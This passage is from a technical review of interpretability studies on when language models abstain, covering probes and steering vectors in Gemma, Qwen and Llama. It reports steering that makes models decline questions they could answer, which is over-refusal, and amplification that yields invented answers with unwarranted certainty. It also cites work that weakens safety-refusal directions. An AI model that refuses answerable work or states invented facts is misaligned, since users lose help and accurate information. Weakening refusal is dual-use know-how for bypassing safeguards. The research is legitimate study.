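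Gemma 3, which withdrew 62.2% of its right answers and 75.1% of its wrong ones, is a better test, and its cosine was also close to zero. This supports Kumaran's account but doesn't settle the matter. A model that abstained based on a genuine but poorly informed estimate of whether it was right would also show a decision signal with little relation to the truth.

Kumaran's control also does not show whether the decision signal emerges largely after the model has committed to its answer, as he infers, or while the model reads the options. At the last token of the question, which comes before both the options and the answer, the probe for the later decision reached only 0.68, and the probe for correctness 0.53. The decision probe's later rise to 0.94 could therefore come from reading the options. Probing the token just before the answer would separate the two explanations. In Gemma 3, some information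 about verbal confidence was already available at that token.

The timing is also less striking because the model reads much the same material twice. To record the activations, Kumaran showed the model its answer as text ("Your previous answer:", followed by the option number). The later prompt, which offers the choice to abstain, presents the same question, options and answer before the instructions. One would expect the model's state after the first reading to carry some information about what it does after the second.

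The questions given to Gemma 4 form two clusters, about three standard deviations apart, along the direction that best predicts whether it abstains. The smaller cluster contains 15.7% of the questions, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. Kumaran interprets this as a nearly categorical signal to commit or abstain, present before the model is told that it can abstain.

That is hard to accept literally, because the abstention rate depends on the wording of a later prompt, which can't affect the model's state just after the answer. When Kumaran removed the cautionary sentences from that prompt, the models generally abstained less, and GPT-4o's rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The close match with 15.3% probably arises because Kumaran fitted the direction to decisions made under one prompt. Any direction chosen to separate two groups will separate them to some extent, although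 the direction chosen for correctness produced much less separation. A safer interpretation is that the state ranks questions by how likely the model is to abstain on them, while the prompt determines how many it declines.

Activations predicted Gemma 3's decisions far better than all the confidence measures together (0.95 against 0.65). Kumaran attributes the extra accuracy to a part of the commitment signal that is missing from the model's reports. It might equally come from signals other than confidence. The abstention prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option, so a model might abstain when the options look odd or are all of a certain type. A probe trained on the decision would detect such features along with any evaluation of the answer.

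### Steering with stated confidence alone

To test whether the state after the answer affects the decision, Kumaran built two steering vectors for Gemma 4. For the first, he contrasted the 100 correctly answered questions that had the highest calibrated confidence with the 100 that had the lowest. He balanced the groups across the four answer positions so that the vector wouldn't simply favour one digit. He built the second in the same way, but used verbal confidence instead.

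The two vectors partly overlap. In layers 31 to 40, where the decision was easiest to predict, their cosine was between 0.35 and 0.48. To isolate what is specific to verbal confidence, Kumaran subtracted the part of the verbal vector that points along the calibrated one:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{verbal only}} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{verbal}} - (\mathbf{v}_{\text{verbal}}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{cal}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{cal}}$$

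Here $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{cal}}$ is the calibrated vector, rescaled to a length of 1. In two dimensions, if the calibrated vector is (1, 0) and the verbal vector is (0.4, 0.92), their dot product is 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 times the calibrated vector from the verbal vector leaves (0, 0.92). Adding this remainder to an activation doesn't change the activation's position along the calibrated direction. The squared cosine between the two original vectors is the share of the verbal vector's squared length that the subtraction removes, which was between 12% and 23% in Kumaran's subtraction. Kumaran also removed the verbal direction from the calibrated vector to get a vector specific to calibrated confidence.

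He then added or subtracted each of these vectors while the model decided whether to commit to its answer. He changed one layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt. The change was 12% of the length of the activation vector, twice the strongest steering that Kumaran and colleagues used on Gemma 3.

Steering towards low verbal confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often, and steering towards high verbal confidence reduced abstention slightly. Steering with the vector specific to calibrated confidence also changed the abstention rate. Kumaran plots these effects but doesn't state their sizes in the text. He attributes the weak effect of high-confidence steering to the low baseline abstention rate. That rate was near 15% on 200 test questions, so steering could remove only about 30 abstentions, and the standard error of the rate is about 2.5 percentage points.

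If the labels are right, both evidence for the answer and something specific to verbal confidence affect the decision to abstain. In Kumaran's behavioural data, the part of verbal confidence that calibrated confidence couldn't explain predicted abstention but hardly predicted correctness, so the verbal-only vector may represent readiness to commit to an answer.

The design addresses the simplest objection to Kumaran and colleagues' steering of Gemma 3, which is that they built their direction from prompts that offered the option to abstain. Because the recordings came from a prompt without an abstention option, the vectors can't contain a response to that option or its label. But they may still contain an inclination to abstain that exists before the option is offered, and Kumaran's probes suggest there is one. The questions with the lowest verbal confidence probably include more that the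 model would later decline than the questions with the highest. If so, the difference between the two averages also includes whatever distinguishes decisions to abstain from decisions to answer.

Subtracting the overlap with calibrated confidence removes the part of the vector most closely related to the evidence for the answer, but not this inclination, which may remain largely intact. This is a problem for the claim that the model abstains because it estimates that its answer is likely to be wrong, though not a serious one for Kumaran's weaker claim that verbal confidence reflects readiness to commit, since the inclination may be exactly what he means by readiness. Testing the stronger claim would require high- and low-confidence groups with equal rates of later abstention.

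The procedure has two limitations. Committing was always option A and abstaining always option B, so a vector that happened to favour the letter B would also have raised the abstention rate. Steering was also compared only with no steering, not with a random vector of the same strength. Opposite effects from adding and subtracting a vector would partly substitute for that control, because disruption alone shouldn't depend on the sign, but the effect in the high-confidence direction was small.

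The result also doesn't yet extend to a second model. In Gemma 3, the verbal and calibrated vectors had a cosine of about 0.80 at the most relevant layer, so about 64% of each vector's squared length overlapped with the other. Kumaran judged what remained of each vector without the overlap too hard to interpret and didn't steer with it. He therefore steered with the separated vectors in only one model, and that model's abstentions on these questions barely tracked correctness.

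### Willingness to answer and familiarity with the subject

A change in abstention doesn't require any change in belief. Suppose the award question has a fifth option, "abstain", with a logit of 4.5. The best real answer, "Sugeno", has a logit of 4, so the model abstains. Two interventions would make it answer:

| | Logit of "Sugeno" | Logit of "abstain" | Probability of "Sugeno" among the four real options |
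|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4 | 4.5 | 0.70 |
| Stronger belief | 5 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| Greater willingness | 4 | 3.5 | 0.70 |

Both interventions have the same effect on the abstention decision. Only comparing the real options distinguishes a stronger belief in "Sugeno" from a greater willingness to answer.

In *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that assign a role to the model, which can make it more or less hesitant to answer. They tested models on a version of MMLU with an explicit option to abstain. The roles mainly changed how willing the models were to answer, and had much less effect on the knowledge behind the answers. The researchers traced the shift from hesitating to answering to about 0.5% of neurons, and could regulate how often the models abstained by changing the activity of these neurons directly.

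Amplifying these neurons in models that lacked the relevant knowledge produced what Huang and colleagues call "unwarranted certainty". Their experiments with transfer between models suggest that the mechanism already exists after pretraining and that instruction tuning only sharpens it.

This makes steering experiments that report only abstention rates harder to interpret, since a vector labelled "confidence" could work by changing the activity of neurons like these. We don't know whether it does so in Gemma, because Huang and colleagues found their neurons by varying the role in the prompt. The neurons that respond to the role may not be the ones that control whether a model abstains on an ordinary trivia question.

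Familiarity is another internal signal that may drive abstention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a circuit that makes a model decline to answer by default. Some features, which are patterns of activity that researchers have matched to concepts, indicate a known entity. These features suppress the circuit, so the model answers. When they suppress it by mistake, the model makes something up. They supported this account with interventions that produced both refusals and invented answers.

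Being familiar with a name is different from being confident in an answer. A model may have been trained on many mentions of Frank Rosenblatt and still have no information about who won the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. If familiarity alone switched off the default of abstaining, the model would answer, and probably get it wrong. This would help explain how a model can be ready to answer without good grounds. The steering vectors might also reflect familiarity rather than confidence, because questions on which the model has low confidence are likely to mention more obscure people and places.

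The probes give some evidence about how much familiarity matters for Gemma's confidence. The subject's name is already in the question, so a signal based on familiarity should be available before the options appear. In Gemma 3, activations at the end of the question barely predicted either measure of confidence. In Gemma 4, they predicted the later decision at 0.68, so the question alone had some influence on abstention, but much less than the question, options and answer together. This evidence is incomplete because the model might store information about the name at the name's own tokens, which these probes didn't cover.

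### Uncertainty, ambiguity and safety

If models have a general disposition to decline, a direction built from one type of abstention should also affect others. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tested this in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* for ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge, and requests it should refuse for safety reasons. They mainly used Qwen3-4B and ran some further tests on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

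Itai and colleagues built the vectors from pairs of prompts that share a template. If the fictional questions came from one dataset and the factual ones from another, the vector would also reflect differences in style and topic. For ambiguity, they paired "When did the film Casino Royale come out?", which is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, with a question that specifies "the 2006 film Casino Royale". For missing knowledge, they replaced a real novel with an invented one in a question about its author. For safety, they paired harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones.

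Each direction was computed from 64 pairs and tested on 128 others. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. In the middle layers, adding the ambiguity or knowledge direction made Qwen abstain more often on the questions that called for it. Adding any of the three also made it decline more questions it could have answered. Random vectors had no systematic effect, so the result didn't come simply from disturbing the model. Vectors built from separately collected datasets had consistently smaller effects than those from matched pairs.

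This last finding is relevant to the Gemma experiments, where the high- and low-confidence groups consisted of different questions with no shared template. It suggests that the mismatch diluted those vectors instead of inflating their effect, but their exact content remains uncertain. Even closely matched prompts don't establish what a direction represents. The knowledge direction comes from real and invented names, so it could represent unfamiliarity with a name just as well as a lack of confidence in an answer.

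An example from Itai and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell belief from disposition. The question was "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?" Without steering, Qwen reasoned its way to an answer of 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it noted in its reasoning that there were several pieces of legislation and asked which bill the user meant. Itai and colleagues take this as a change in the model's recognition of uncertainty. But a model pushed towards declining might also produce a plausible reason for doing so. The increase in abstentions on clear questions fits both explanations, since steering could have created either a false impression of ambiguity or a reluctance to answer.

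Steering along one direction also affected the other types of abstention, though unevenly. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed abstention on questions about invented entities but had no effect on safety refusals. Steering along either the knowledge direction or the safety direction affected both other types. In one example, steering along the safety direction changed a purely factual reply. Qwen at first failed to recall a character named Susie Trenton, who is fictional even within the film in question, but after steering it named an invented actress.

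Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, reached a different conclusion about safety refusal and abstention from lack of knowledge, which he calls epistemic abstention. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were almost perpendicular in most layers. Weakening safety refusal left the rate of epistemic abstention roughly where it was, at 0.88 compared with 0.82 before, a difference that could be due to chance. He concludes that the two behaviours don't depend on the same dominant direction. The measured cosines are:

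| Source | Model | Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | knowledge and safety | 0.190 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | ambiguity and knowledge | 0.163 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | ambiguity and safety | 0.092 |
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | knowledge and safety, average over layers | 0.049 |
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | knowledge and safety, highest layer | 0.183 |
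| Aaliyan | Qwen3-8B | knowledge and safety | −0.039 |
| Aaliyan | Gemma-2-9B | knowledge and safety | 0.123 |

The highest cosine in Llama is almost the same as the cosine in Qwen3-4B, yet Itai and colleagues describe the directions as sharing a component, while Aaliyan calls them distinct. Both descriptions are accurate. In Qwen3-4B, random vectors typically had cosines within 0.02 of zero, so 0.19 is far too large to be chance. But its square is 0.036, so the directions share less than 4% of their squared length.

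Even a small overlap can matter when the steering is strong. Itai and colleagues mostly used a strength of 16, and steering that strongly along the knowledge direction also moves the activations by 16 × 0.19, or about 3 units, along the safety direction. Their vectors had noticeable effects at small strengths, so 3 units may be enough to explain some of the influence on other types of abstention. The overlap can't explain why that influence is uneven, because the cosine between two directions is symmetric. Steering along either the ambiguity or the safety direction moves the activations equally far along the other, yet only steering along the safety direction had an effect. This may be partly because Qwen already declined all the harmful requests, which left no room for an increase.

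Two other studies that Itai and colleagues discuss give more support to a shared component. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for these two types of refusal in three models and their fine-tuned versions. The directions shared a dominant component and differed mainly in the late layers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models Than a Single Direction*, Joad and colleagues (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for many kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them had a similar effect on how often the model refused, both when it should and when it shouldn't.

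These results fit a partly shared inclination to decline, combined with signals specific to each reason for declining, better than a single switch for every kind of abstention. The size of the shared part seems to depend on the model and on how the researchers built the directions. The steering experiments on Gemma used only trivia questions, so they can't show how much of their effect came through a shared inclination.

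A probe's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate whether a signal affects behaviour. In Aaliyan's study, a linear probe identified epistemic abstention with 100% accuracy on prompts outside its training set, but removing the corresponding direction only weakly affected behaviour. Itai and colleagues found almost the opposite for ambiguity. They measured how well each direction's two groups of prompts separate in the activations by dividing the distance between the groups' averages by the spread within the groups. In the middle layers, this ratio rose to 1.15 for missing knowledge and 2.65 for safety. It didn't rise notably for ambiguity, but the ambiguity direction still changed how often the model abstained.

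Ambiguity may be easier to detect in individual neurons than in the activations as a whole. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, report that a few neurons, often only one, carry enough information to identify an ambiguous question. When they changed the activity of these neurons, models that had confidently answered ambiguous questions began to abstain or ask for clarification. A measure that combines thousands of activation values could easily miss a signal concentrated in so few neurons.
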